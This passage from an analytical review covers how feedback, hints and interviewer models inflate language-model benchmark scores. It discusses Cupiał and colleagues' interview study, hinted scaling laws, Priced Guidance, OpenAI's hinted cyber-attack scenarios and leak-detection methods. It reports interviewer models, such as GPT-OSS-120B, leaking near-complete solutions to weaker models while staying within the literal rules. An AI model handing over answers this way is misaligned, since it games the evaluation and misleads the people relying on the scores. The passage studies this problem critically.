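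The measured benefit of feedback therefore depends on the retry baseline. An interviewee that must revise a failed answer gets as many attempts as one that starts afresh, but it may do worse because the failed answer misleads it. If researchers compare feedback only with revision without feedback, some of the benefit they find may come only from offsetting this disadvantage.

### Thirteen models, each in both roles

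In June 2026, Cupiał and colleagues released a much larger comparison. They adapted the exchange from *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), where the same model can play both roles because the interviewer's only advantage is access to information such as the correct answer. They removed that advantage from their main experiment.

The experiments used thirteen open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. Every model interviewed every model, including itself, giving 169 pairs. Each pair worked on four sets of tasks: 512 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, 512 programming problems from Codeforces, 300 language puzzles from BBEH Linguini, and 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In a Linguini puzzle, the solver must work out unfamiliar rules. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored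 grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The interviewee had up to ten attempts, and the checker ended the exchange at the first correct one. After a failure, the interviewer had to pinpoint the mistake and give "the most informative piece of information" without revealing the final answer. In the retry baseline, which the researchers call self-refinement, the interviewee was only asked to correct its previous solution. Both conditions had the same stopping rule, so the benefit of stopping at a correct answer cancels out when they are compared. The handicap of seeing a failed answer may not cancel out, and the researchers did not run fresh, independent attempts to check.

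Besides acc@K and the raw and normalized gains, they report the average of acc@k over all ten attempts, which they call auc:

$$\text{auc} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\text{acc@}k$$

The auc is higher when a model improves in fewer attempts. A model that solves 20% of the tasks on the first attempt and 60% from the second onwards has an auc of 0.56. If it stays at 20% until the tenth attempt and then reaches 60%, its auc is 0.24, although acc@10 and both gains are the same.

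The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the thirteen interviewees. The last four columns are for ten attempts. For the final column, the researchers picked the interviewer that produced the highest score for each interviewee.

| Tasks | First attempt | Retries only | Own feedback | Average interviewer | Best interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
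| Codeforces | 33.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| BBEH Linguini | 3.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10.1 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 |

Retries produced about half of the gain interviewees made with their best interviewer, and about two thirds or more of the gain they made with an average one.

The column for the best interviewer somewhat overstates the benefit of interviewing, because the researchers chose each winner using the same scores they report. If all thirteen interviewers were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the highest score would still be about 3 points above the average. This is too small to explain the 16.6-point lead over retries on Omni-MATH, so good interviewers did help. For an interviewer chosen without knowing the results, the 8.2 points in the average column are a better estimate of the gain.

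The retry baseline matches self-feedback in number of attempts but not in computation. Each message from the interviewer could run to 8,192 tokens, including reasoning hidden from the interviewee, so a model that gives itself feedback can do up to twice as much reasoning per attempt as one that only retries. "Own feedback" on Codeforces and ARC also includes information that the model did not produce itself. On Codeforces the interviewer receives the program's test results, and on ARC it receives a report that can include how the submitted grid differs from the hidden correct one.

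The average for own feedback on Omni-MATH also describes few of the models well. All four Qwen models did better with own feedback than with unguided retries, by 3 to 29 points, while the two GPT-OSS models, the two smallest Gemmas and two of the three Llamas did worse. In their ICML abstract, Cupiał and colleagues call this difference "often small", which fits the averages better than the individual models' results.

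Most of the improvement came early. The second attempt contributed between 31% and 58% of the total gain, depending on the tasks, and the first five attempts contributed 71% to 87%. Retries alone also have diminishing returns, so this pattern doesn't show that the early hints were especially good. For example, a model with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would make 31% of its total gain over ten attempts on the second attempt, and 79% by the fifth.

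### An ARC score that does not fit

In the results for individual models, subtracting the gain from the final score gives the score on the first attempt. For Gemma 4 31B on ARC, that score is 10.5% in the retry condition and 53.3% in the condition where it gave itself feedback. The model receives no feedback before the first attempt in either condition, so the two scores should be nearly the same, and a difference of 43 points on 400 puzzles is too large to be due to chance.

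The 10.5% figure is almost certainly the wrong one. The same model started at 53.7% with its best interviewer, and Cupiał and colleagues write that it starts much higher on ARC than GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 28.2%. They don't mention the discrepancy, but something must have gone wrong in the retry run. Answers that were cut off or in the wrong format would have this effect.

One of the thirteen models, Gemma 4 31B, has a considerable effect on the ARC averages. Without it, they are about 17.9% for retries, 22.9% for own feedback and 29.7% for the best interviewer. The lead over retries shrinks from 8.7 points to 5.0 for own feedback, and from 15.0 to 11.8 for the best interviewer. Comparing gains instead of final scores changes almost nothing. Feedback still beats retries on ARC, but the lead of own feedback there is now about the same as the 4.7 points on Omni-MATH, so ARC no longer stands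 out as the benchmark where own feedback helps most, which is what the researchers report.

The mismatches on Codeforces are smaller and have the opposite effect. Three of the Qwen models started 6 to 8 points higher in the retry run than when they gave themselves feedback, which makes feedback look slightly less useful than it was.

### How much depends on the interviewee

Cupiał and colleagues also found that, across the 169 pairs, the identity of the interviewee explains between 80% and 96% of the variation in gain, depending on the tasks, and the identity of the interviewer between 1% and 13%. (These figures are from the appendix, and those in the main text differ slightly.) They conclude that improvement is limited mainly by the interviewee's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct attempt.

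The percentages don't establish this, because the gains they are based on include the effect of retries. If every message had been blank, differences between interviewees would still have accounted for nearly all of the variation, since some models benefit much more than others from another attempt. On Omni-MATH, retries alone raised the smallest Llama's score by 7 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 50. A fairer test would first subtract each model's gain from retries. After that subtraction, the gain on Omni-MATH with the best interviewer ranges from less than 1 point for GPT-OSS-120B to 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Interviewees clearly differ in how much they gain from feedback, but the published percentages overstate how well the experiment isolates that ability.

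The same problem affects the example the researchers use to show that solving a task and using feedback are different abilities. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of the problems on the first attempt and Gemma 4 31B solved 57.5%. After ten attempts with feedback, averaged over all interviewers, Gemma had solved 91.1% and GPT-OSS-120B about 81%. But Gemma also overtook GPT-OSS-120B when they retried without feedback, finishing at 84.2% against 77.5%. On BBEH Linguini, Gemma again started behind and finished ahead, both with feedback and with retries alone. Gemma gained more from feedback than GPT-OSS-120B did, but it would have finished ahead on both sets of tasks without it.

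The choice of interviewer still matters in practice. For a given interviewee, the best and worst interviewers differed by an average of 16 points on Omni-MATH and Codeforces, 12 on BBEH Linguini and 9 on ARC.

Models that solve tasks better tend to be better interviewers, but the link is weak. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the interviewers by their own first-attempt scores and by how well each interviewee did with them. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.53 on Codeforces, 0.44 on BBEH Linguini, 0.33 on ARC and 0.21 on Omni-MATH. In 30% to 41% of pairs of interviewers, the better solver was the worse interviewer.

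Some of this weakness may come from the first-attempt scores, which the researchers call a noisy measure. Gemma 4 26B was the best interviewer for ten of the thirteen models on Omni-MATH, including GPT-OSS-120B, which solved more than twice as many problems on its own first attempt. Gemma 4 26B scored only about 24% on its first attempt, compared with about 45% for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, but reached 67% when it gave itself feedback. It may have started so far behind the smaller model because it ran out of space before finishing its answers. If so, its first score understates its mathematical ability, and its success as an interviewer is less surprising.

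In the main experiment, both models saw only the latest turn of the conversation. In additional runs with the four Gemma models, showing five turns instead of one raised AUC by 0.094 on Omni-MATH and by 0.123 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, the increase was about 0.21 when the interviewer was the better solver and 0.05 otherwise. Choi and colleagues had found that a long record of past attempts made small models repeat their errors, so the benefit of showing more turns seems to depend on whether the models can pick out what matters in the record. It is unclear from these runs whether the interviewer or the interviewee made good use of the extra turns.

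### Giving the interviewer the answer

The Gemma runs also tested what happens when the interviewer sees the final answer or the whole reference solution. These results are averages over the sixteen pairs, with five turns visible:

| Tasks | What the interviewer also sees | auc without it | auc with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | Final answer | 0.151 | 0.331 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Final answer | 0.303 | 0.328 |
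| Omni-MATH | Final answer | 0.428 | 0.475 |
| Omni-MATH | Full solution | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| Codeforces | Reference program | 0.547 | 0.556 |

Access to the answer raised the share of puzzles solved (acc@10) from 0.195 to 0.463 on BBEH Linguini and from 0.362 to 0.408 on ARC. The reference program made almost no difference on Codeforces, where the interviewer already learns a good deal from the test results about what is wrong.

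Cupiał and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that the answer helps when the interviewer would otherwise struggle to find the right correction. That is reasonable for BBEH Linguini, where even the best models solved few puzzles at first. But a leak would also have the largest effect there, because an interviewer that can't solve a puzzle can't reveal the answer unless it has been given it. The Omni-MATH result doesn't settle the question either. The full solution helped no more than the final answer alone, which suggests that interviewers weren't copying out steps. However, a model that knows only the final answer can often steer another model to it.

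The researchers therefore checked the messages for leaks. They showed another language model the solution, the interviewee's attempt and the interviewer's message, and asked whether the message revealed confidential information that trivially helped solve the problem. This judge model flagged at most 5% of the messages for any interviewer. It flagged consistently lower rates of messages from interviewers without access to the answer than from those with access, and the differences were mainly among the smaller models.

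The low rate of leaks per message is only partly reassuring, because an interviewee can receive nine messages on one task. If each message had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in nine messages would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. This is close to a worst case, since most exchanges ended sooner and most interviewers presumably leaked less, but leaks in a few percent of messages can still affect a noticeable share of the tasks solved late. The researchers also don't report comparing the judge's decisions with people's, which is one of several ways to test for leaks.

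The audit covered only Omni-MATH and BBEH Linguini, with one fairly strong interviewee, Gemma 4 26B, so it did not examine the most suspicious gains. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, solved 1.8% of the Codeforces problems with retries and 1.6% with its own feedback, but 21.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as the interviewer. Good diagnoses alone are very unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gain in such a small model. More likely, GPT-OSS-120B worked out the solutions itself and described them in enough detail for the Llama to write them down.

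The only complete dialogue Cupiał and colleagues publish is an example of this, although they present it as two models working together. GPT-OSS-120B interviewed Gemma 4 31B about an ARC puzzle whose output is four copies of a colored shape, arranged in a cross. Gemma recognized this but oriented some of the copies incorrectly, because it used reflections where the examples had rotations. GPT-OSS-120B replied that the left copy is the original, the top one is turned 90° clockwise, the right one 180° and the bottom one 270°. It also explained how turning the copies changes their height and width, and told Gemma to assemble the output accordingly. Gemma did so and passed.

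The message did not break the instructions, since it never stated the final grid. But an ARC puzzle tests whether the solver can infer the rule from the examples, and this message gave the whole rule, so Gemma only had to apply it. The leak audit did not cover ARC, and the puzzle counts as one that Gemma solved with feedback.

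## Giving a model a measured share of the solution

GPT-OSS-120B gave Gemma far more help by explaining how to rotate each copy of the shape than it would have with a hint like "check the orientation", yet either would count as one message. Evaluators can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much of the solution to reveal and giving every model the same amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, although its main purpose was forecasting.

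Developers often train several small models to predict how well a much larger one will do before training it. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the small models' results and extend it. This tends to fail on a hard test because the small models all score close to zero, and almost any curve could fit those scores. If the small models see part of the solution, they score higher and their scores begin to differ.

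### Three ways to set the amount of help

The hint level, $H$, is the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test. Suppose Ana buys four boxes of 12 pencils and gives nine away, and the problem is to find how many she has left. The reference solution, without its last line, is "Four boxes hold 48 pencils, so subtract the nine she gave away."

Truncation gives the model the first part of this text. At $H = 0.5$, that is the first six of the twelve words: "Four boxes hold 48 pencils, so". Masking gives it the same share of the words, but software picks them at random and hides the rest: "Four ___ hold ___ pencils, ___ subtract ___ nine ___ ___ away". Here truncation reveals the multiplication and masking reveals the subtraction, so equal shares of the text can provide quite different help.

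Logit mixing doesn't show the model any text. A language model writes by giving a score, or logit, to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picking from those with high scores. In this method a stronger model, the teacher, also scores the tokens, and software adds the two sets of scores:

$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

If the tested model gives "16" a score of 3 and "48" a score of 1, while the teacher gives them 0 and 5, then 16 is ahead at $H = 0$ and 48 is ahead once $H$ exceeds 0.4. $H$ has no upper limit, and at very high values the teacher in effect writes the whole answer.

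For truncation and masking, the reference solution must not state the final answer, because otherwise $H$ would be little more than the chance that the model sees the answer. The researchers had one model write solutions to the harder problems, then had a model rewrite them to stop before the last step. A text search and an inspection found that 4 of 600 solutions on AIME, and 2 of 1,760 on the other hard test, still stated the answer.

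They were apparently less strict with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They deleted the line with the final answer, but describe hiding the answer elsewhere in the solution only for truncation. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually ends in the answer, so some of the improvement under masking may come from copying it.

### How help trades against size

The GSM8K tests used Delphi, a set of language models that share one training recipe and differ in size. Its twelve training budgets run from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). The researchers tested released models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families on AIME and on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many academic fields.

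Under masking and truncation, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level for every model, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. Under masking it climbed steadily, while under truncation it changed little until the model saw most of the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe all of a family's results with one formula, in which $B$ replaces one of their symbols to avoid using $L$ twice:

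$$L(C,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

- $L(C,H)$ is the predicted accuracy of a model of size $C$ at hint level $H$. For Delphi, $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, so one unit means ten times as much. For the other families it is the logarithm of the number of parameters.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
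- $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strongly size and help push a model up that curve, and $\beta_3$ shifts the whole curve to one side.
- $A$ is the level at which accuracy stops rising. It can be below 100%, since a weak model may fail even with the full solution in front of it.
- $B$ is the lower end of the S-curve, and $F$ is a floor under the prediction. Accuracy stays at the floor until size and help together are enough to lift it.

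The six numbers $A$, $B$, $F$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ fit an entire family. The formula's predictions differed from the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 percentage points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing.

Size and help enter as a sum, so one can replace the other. Adding $\Delta H$ of help has the same effect as adding $(\beta_2/\beta_1)\,\Delta H$ to $C$, so $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is the exchange rate between help and size. In the Delphi results, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% without help. With half of the solution's words visible under masking, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. An unassisted model would need about $10^{22}$ FLOPs or more to reach that score, around 1,100 times as much computation, or three units of $C$. Seeing half of the words therefore helped the smallest of these models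 at least as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. If the exchange rate were constant, each further tenth of the words would be equivalent to about a fourfold increase in training computation.

This rate is approximate and applies only to Delphi models given masked solutions on GSM8K. It comes from scores near the floor, where the formula fits masking worst, and copied answers may have inflated the hinted scores. With truncation, the Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12% even when they saw the whole solution, so the exchange rate for half of the text must be far lower.

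### Forecasting the score without help

To forecast a large model's score, the researchers fit the formula to the small models' scores at all hint levels, then enter the large model's size and set $H$ to 0. They use the hinted scores only to help determine the shape of the curve, not as a substitute for the unassisted score.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 points by using logit mixing on models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computation only reduced the error to 12 points.

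The result depends on data beyond the original Delphi set. The researchers trained extra copies of most of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. Across nine choices of which small models to include, the mean error was 3.3 points with these copies and 10.2 without them. Delphi also has only one model at the largest size, so every forecast is compared with a single number.

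Across all the families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. Part of this difference comes from cases where the standard method has almost no information to use. For example, given the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. The average of the two forecasts beat the standard method in seventeen of the nineteen comparisons that used masking and truncation.

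On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the computation of the models in the fit, masking alone gave forecasts well below the true score and truncation alone gave forecasts well above it. Averaging the two partly cancelled these errors, but nothing in the two methods guarantees the same on another test.

The researchers also tested extra attempts as a form of help. They counted a task as solved if any of $k$ independent attempts succeeded and set $H = \log_2 k$, so each unit of help doubles the number of attempts. This usually beat the standard method but did worse than the average of masking and truncation. Extra attempts therefore seem to have been less informative about the larger models than parts of the solution were.

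### Help that hides the difference between models

In another experiment, the researchers simply replaced the model's answer with the correct one some of the time. If this happens with probability $H$, and the model's unassisted accuracy is $a$, the assisted accuracy is

$$H + (1-H)\,a$$

At $H = 0.4$, every model with an unassisted score of zero scores 40%, however close it may be to solving the problems. If an assisted score follows from the unassisted score by a fixed rule, anyone could calculate it without running the test, so it adds no information. The researchers prove that no forecasting method can gain anything from such scores.

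An interviewer that gives away the answer produces a similar result. Its hint raises the score, but the size of the increase reflects little about the interviewee beyond an ability to copy. This also fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who found that replacement code narrowed the gap between the best and worst models in their interviews. Help is informative only if how well a model uses it depends on the ability that the test is meant to measure.

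The same setting can give different models different amounts of help. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to Qwen2.5 on AIME, using a larger Qwen2.5 model as the teacher, the smaller models outscored the bigger ones at intermediate levels. The smaller models' logits were closer together, so adding the same amount from the teacher changed their top choice more often. When the teacher and the tested model preferred different tokens at $H = 1$, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely removed the problem and cut the forecasting error from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the failure and tested it only on AIME, so they present it as a possible fix.

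They also found that at moderate and high levels of logit mixing, accuracy improved if they gave the tested model no weight. At those levels, mixing in the tested model mostly made the teacher less accurate.

### Ranking weak models with fewer attempts

Hints can also help rank models whose scores are nearly the same. The researchers chose seven models with unassisted scores between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. They established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on HLE, then tested how well a ranking from a few attempts matched it. They measured the match with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for an identical order and averages 0 for a random order.

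With one attempt per problem, $\tau$ was 0.33 higher on AIME and 0.27 higher on HLE with truncation hints at a mix of levels than without hints. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a gain of 0.33 is equivalent to correcting three or four wrongly ordered pairs. Matching these results without hints took about five attempts per problem on AIME and six on HLE.

The hints make the ranking less noisy but can also bias it, since some models may be better at using them. With a larger budget of $k$ attempts, the researchers therefore still spend only one on a hinted question and give the unassisted score a weight of

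$$\alpha_k = \frac{k-1}{k-1+8}$$

The weight is 0 with one attempt and 0.5 with nine, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. If the hints mislead, enough unassisted attempts will correct the ranking. Masking on AIME needed this safeguard because the model families benefited from the hints at different rates, so one hinted attempt ranked the models no better than one unassisted attempt.

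It is less clear that the models' true order, by test score, reflects their ability. On HLE, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranks below the 1.5-billion version, although it scores 13.3% on AIME and the smaller model scores 0.7%. The hints helped to recover that order, but scores this low may be a poor guide to which model is better. The researchers make a similar point about HLE, where the order of the seven models by average accuracy was almost unrelated to their order by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded.

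### Why an improvised hint has no scale

$H$ is a crude measure because revealing half of the words does not remove half of the difficulty, and the three methods give different results at the same level. It is still useful because every model is tested without help and at many levels of help set by the same rule. Evaluators can then read an assisted score as a point on a curve, with the unassisted score at one end.

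A hint that an interviewer writes during the conversation can't be placed on such a curve. Its length doesn't indicate its strength, and a struggling interviewee tends to get more explicit help, as in the DevAI interviews. Neither an unassisted score nor a retry baseline measures how much help the messages contained.

Fixed help loses the main advantage of an interview, that the interviewer can respond to the model's mistake. If a model multiplies four by 12 correctly and then forgets to subtract, showing it the first half of the solution doesn't help. As a compromise, evaluators could write a sequence of prompts for each problem in advance, like those Campione and Brown used with learners, and run every model at every level.

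### Charging for each answer

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) found a way to measure the help a language model gets in a conversation. They wanted to know how likely a model is to come up with the central idea of a research paper it has never seen. That chance is far too small to estimate by repeated attempts, so they let the model question a guide, another language model that has a summary of the paper.

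The model under test writes a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each option before the guide answers. The guide can only pick an option and can't write hints. If that option had probability $p$, the answer counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits of help, so an answer to which the model had given a high probability counts as almost none. In the paper's example, the target is ResNet, a well-known neural network design. The model's first question is about the field, and it gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so learning that this is correct counts as 1.74 bits.

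The total, $K$, puts a limit on how badly the model could do alone. Suppose nobody guides it, and it instead picks each answer at random according to its own probabilities. The chance that it makes all the same choices is the product of those probabilities, which is $2^{-K}$. Its chance of reaching the idea is therefore at least $2^{-K}$, and could be higher, since other choices may also lead there. The three answers in the ResNet illustration cost 7.38 bits, for a chance of at least 1 in 167. (If the judge that compares the final idea with the target accepts it only some of the time, this adds to the cost.)

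Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 papers from May to September 2026. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to recover a paper's central object and mechanism, equivalent to a chance of about $10^{-21}$ without help. The researchers warn against concluding that models can't have good ideas, because each figure is for one particular idea out of a vast number of possible ones. With a guide, Anthropic's Opus 5 recovered the central idea of 74 of the 87 papers, but reporting only that 85% success rate would be misleading because it leaves out how much help the model needed.

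For those 74 papers, finding missing keywords used the most bits, 43.7 of an average 72.2. In about a fifth of the keyword questions, none of the phrases the model offered was right, and the guide had to confirm the first two letters of the missing one. These cases accounted for 45% of the bits used on keyword questions.

The score also seems to depend little on the guide, whereas the choice of interviewer often made a large difference to the assisted scores in the interviews of Cupiał and colleagues. On 40 earlier papers, with a looser standard for success, Opus 5 needed a median of 45.0 bits with Fable 5 as guide and 44.9 with Opus 5. This evidence is limited because it compares only two guides, both from one company. The guide can also return to an earlier question and try another route, but those retries add to the model's total.

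This gives evaluators a real scale, but the guide can only answer what the model asks. It can't point out a mistake the model hasn't detected, which most of the interviewers in earlier sections were meant to do. The measured amount of help also depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, because the same answer counts as more help if the model gave the right option too low a probability.

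### Fixed help in OpenAI's security tests

AI developers have used fixed levels of help to judge whether a model is close to a dangerous capability. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, describes two scenarios, each with three versions. In the first version, the model got only the goal and a way into the network. In the second, it also got a rough plan, and in the third, partial code for the solution.

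None of the models solved either scenario unaided or with the plan, though the plan helped ChatGPT agent complete more of the intermediate steps in both. With the partial code, ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all solved both scenarios with high accuracy. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was little different from its predecessors and below the company's threshold for "High" capability in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had reported only the results with code, the same models would have looked able to carry out the attacks.

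A month later, in its report on GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the test to five scenarios and dropped the version with code because it was too easy. It kept the unassisted score as its main measure and reported the results with a plan separately. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario without help, in two of 30 trials. With the plan, it solved that scenario consistently and three others at least once. OpenAI decided that this was not a significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed "a nontrivial amount of aid" for the other scenarios, which an ordinary assisted score would have counted as solved.

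The two sets of scores are hard to compare, however. The unassisted score is the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while the score with a plan is the chance of success in a single attempt. By the usual calculation, a model that succeeds once in 30 unassisted trials scores 40%. If the plan tripled its successes to three in 30, its score with the plan would be only 10%, so subtracting one score from the other would make the plan look harmful.

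The number of trials also affects whether a model appears able to do something at all. ChatGPT agent failed the easier of the original scenarios in all 16 unassisted trials in July, but succeeded in one of 30 in August. If its true success rate was one in 30, it would have a 58% chance of failing 16 trials in a row, so the new result is not evidence of improvement.

By March 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking passed all five of these scenarios and six of ten newer ones, where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. OpenAI described no version with hints. GPT-5-thinking-mini had already solved four of the five when given a plan, so success with help may have been an early sign of success without it. But in its GPT-5 report, OpenAI described no model solving the fifth, even with a plan, and five scenarios are too few to show how reliable such a sign is.

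## How hints are checked for leaked answers

Evaluators who decide in advance what help to give, as OpenAI did, can check all of it before the test begins. An interviewer model makes up its hints during the test, so evaluators need another way to guard against hints that give the answer away. Researchers have hidden the answer from the interviewer, searched the hints for the answer, asked people or another model to judge the hints, and tested whether a guesser can work out the answer from the hint alone, but each method lets some leaks through.

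### Hiding the answer from the questioner

In the early twentieth century, a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary movements by his trainer, who was unaware of making them. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of Pfungst's experiments compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not.

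Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of an addition test. Von Osten, the horse's owner, whispered one number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst repeated each test immediately with the questioners knowing the sum, so tiredness or a bad mood is unlikely to explain the failures.

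Wang and colleagues and Cupiał and colleagues made a comparison similar to Pfungst's by testing interviewers with and without the reference solution. Pfungst's questioners had no legitimate way to help the horse with its sums, so any benefit from their knowing the answer had to be a leak. An interviewer, however, may also use the answer to diagnose mistakes.

An interviewer that hasn't been given the solution can also work it out for itself, which Pfungst's questioners couldn't do because they knew only one of the two numbers. GPT-OSS-120B hadn't been given the solution to the ARC puzzle when it told Gemma how far to rotate each copy of the shape. A comparison of interviewers with and without the solution would count that message as free of leaked answers.

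### Searching the hint for the answer

The easiest check is a program that searches the hint for the answer. If the answer appears, evaluators can discard the hint or mask the answer, as Jiang and colleagues did in their study of feedback friction. The program misses hints that give the answer away without stating it, such as "one more than 41" when the answer is 42.

In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) measured how much such a search misses. They gave 41 adults 30 short science questions, 20 of which came with up to four hints each. The hints came from Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, which was given the answer. After each question, the participants saw the correct answer and marked which hints had given it away, rating 1,149 hints in all.

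When the search flagged a hint, the participants agreed 83% of the time, but the search found only 7.5% of the hints that they said gave the answer away. It misses changes of form, such as "volcanic" for "volcano", and descriptions of the answer. For example, one question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and a hint said that it was the first element on the periodic table without using the word "hydrogen".

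A leaked program is harder to search for than a single leaked word, because the interviewer can rename every variable or describe the code in English. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *ConvCodeWorld*, which turned 1,140 Python problems into conversations with up to ten rounds of feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o played either a novice, who mostly restated error messages, or an expert, who compared the interviewee's program with the reference code.

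The leak check compared scores after expert feedback with scores when the interviewee saw the reference code. It also counted how often the feedback mentioned the "ground truth code" or included a corrected program. GPT-4o served as the interviewer partly because it was the least likely to leak the code.

These checks should catch an interviewer that copies out the solution, but they would miss a hint such as "sort the orders by date, keep a running total for each customer, and return the largest", which leaves little to design even though it contains no code. After ten rounds of expert feedback and compiler messages, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score rose from 35.2% to 83.1%, compared with 51.1% for the best single attempt by any model on these problems. CodeLlama-7B's score rose only from 21.8% to 55.2%. CodeLlama would probably have done better if the feedback had regularly contained the finished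 program, but partial leaks could still explain both models' scores.

Han and colleagues also made a fixed version of the test, in which every model receives the feedback that GPT-4o wrote for CodeLlama's programs. It ranked models much as the live version did, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Because the feedback is fixed, people could read it all once and remove the leaks before testing more models.

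### Asking another model to judge

A language model can recognize a paraphrase, so evaluators often use one as a judge. Jangra and Muresan gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the question, the answer and the hints, and asked whether the hints revealed too much. It flagged 18.3% of the hints that participants had marked as leaks, more than twice as many as the text search found. However, participants had marked only 26.6% of the hints it flagged. They marked about 16% of all hints, so a judge that flagged hints at random would have been right about that often.

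The disagreement may come partly from the setup, because the judge's instructions don't define "too much" and the judge received all the hints for a question together, while the participants rated them one by one. But people and models can also differ in what they can infer from a hint. One question asked for the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, and a hint mentioned the main component of bauxite, a common ore. Gemma labeled this a leak and the participant did not. Someone who has never heard of bauxite learns nothing from the hint, but most language models can surely identify it as an ore of aluminum. For an interview with a language model, Gemma's label may therefore be the better one.

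The measured leak rate can depend heavily on the test. On 1,000 other questions, the text search found leaks in 2.2% of the hint sequences that Mistral Small had written in advance, while Gemma found leaks in 38.2% of them.

Hints that respond to wrong answers seem to leak more often than hints written in advance. Averaged over 18 models, the leak rate was 17 percentage points higher by the text search and 20 points higher by Gemma's judgment. The wrong answers in this comparison came from the multiple-choice version of the questions, and some were so odd that they may have pushed the models towards revealing the answer. In the study with people, the gap was smaller, with leak rates of 18% and 15%.

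A judge that assesses one message at a time can also miss an answer leaked across several messages. Suppose the answer is 42, and the interviewer says in three successive messages that it is more than 40, less than 44 and a multiple of 6. No single message gives the answer away, but together they leave only one possibility. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in at most 5% of any interviewer's messages, but their audit could have missed leaks of this kind because its judge assessed each message separately.

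### Guessing from the hint alone

A recovery probe checks a hint for leaked answers without anyone having to define how much information is too much. It uses two guessers, neither of which sees the question. One sees only the answer options, and the other also sees the hint. If the second guesser does better, the hint must contain information about the answer.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used such a probe in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* to check hints for questions about photographs. Their system is meant to improve models rather than test them, so it sends a hint before the model answers. To get training examples, they showed GPT-5 the correct answer, an explanation of it and the model's wrong answer, and had it write hints. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to write similar hints from the photograph and question alone. The small model never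 sees the correct answer during the test, but it may have learned to reveal its best guess in the hint.

A second copy of GPT-5 edited the training hints. It required changes to 8.4% of the first-round hints, and the researchers discarded the 2.6% of all proposed hints that still broke the rules at the end. Besides leaking the answer, a hint could break the rules by expressing certainty, including unnecessary reasoning, or failing to contrast two plausible alternatives. The share that leaked the answer is therefore unknown and could be much smaller than these figures.

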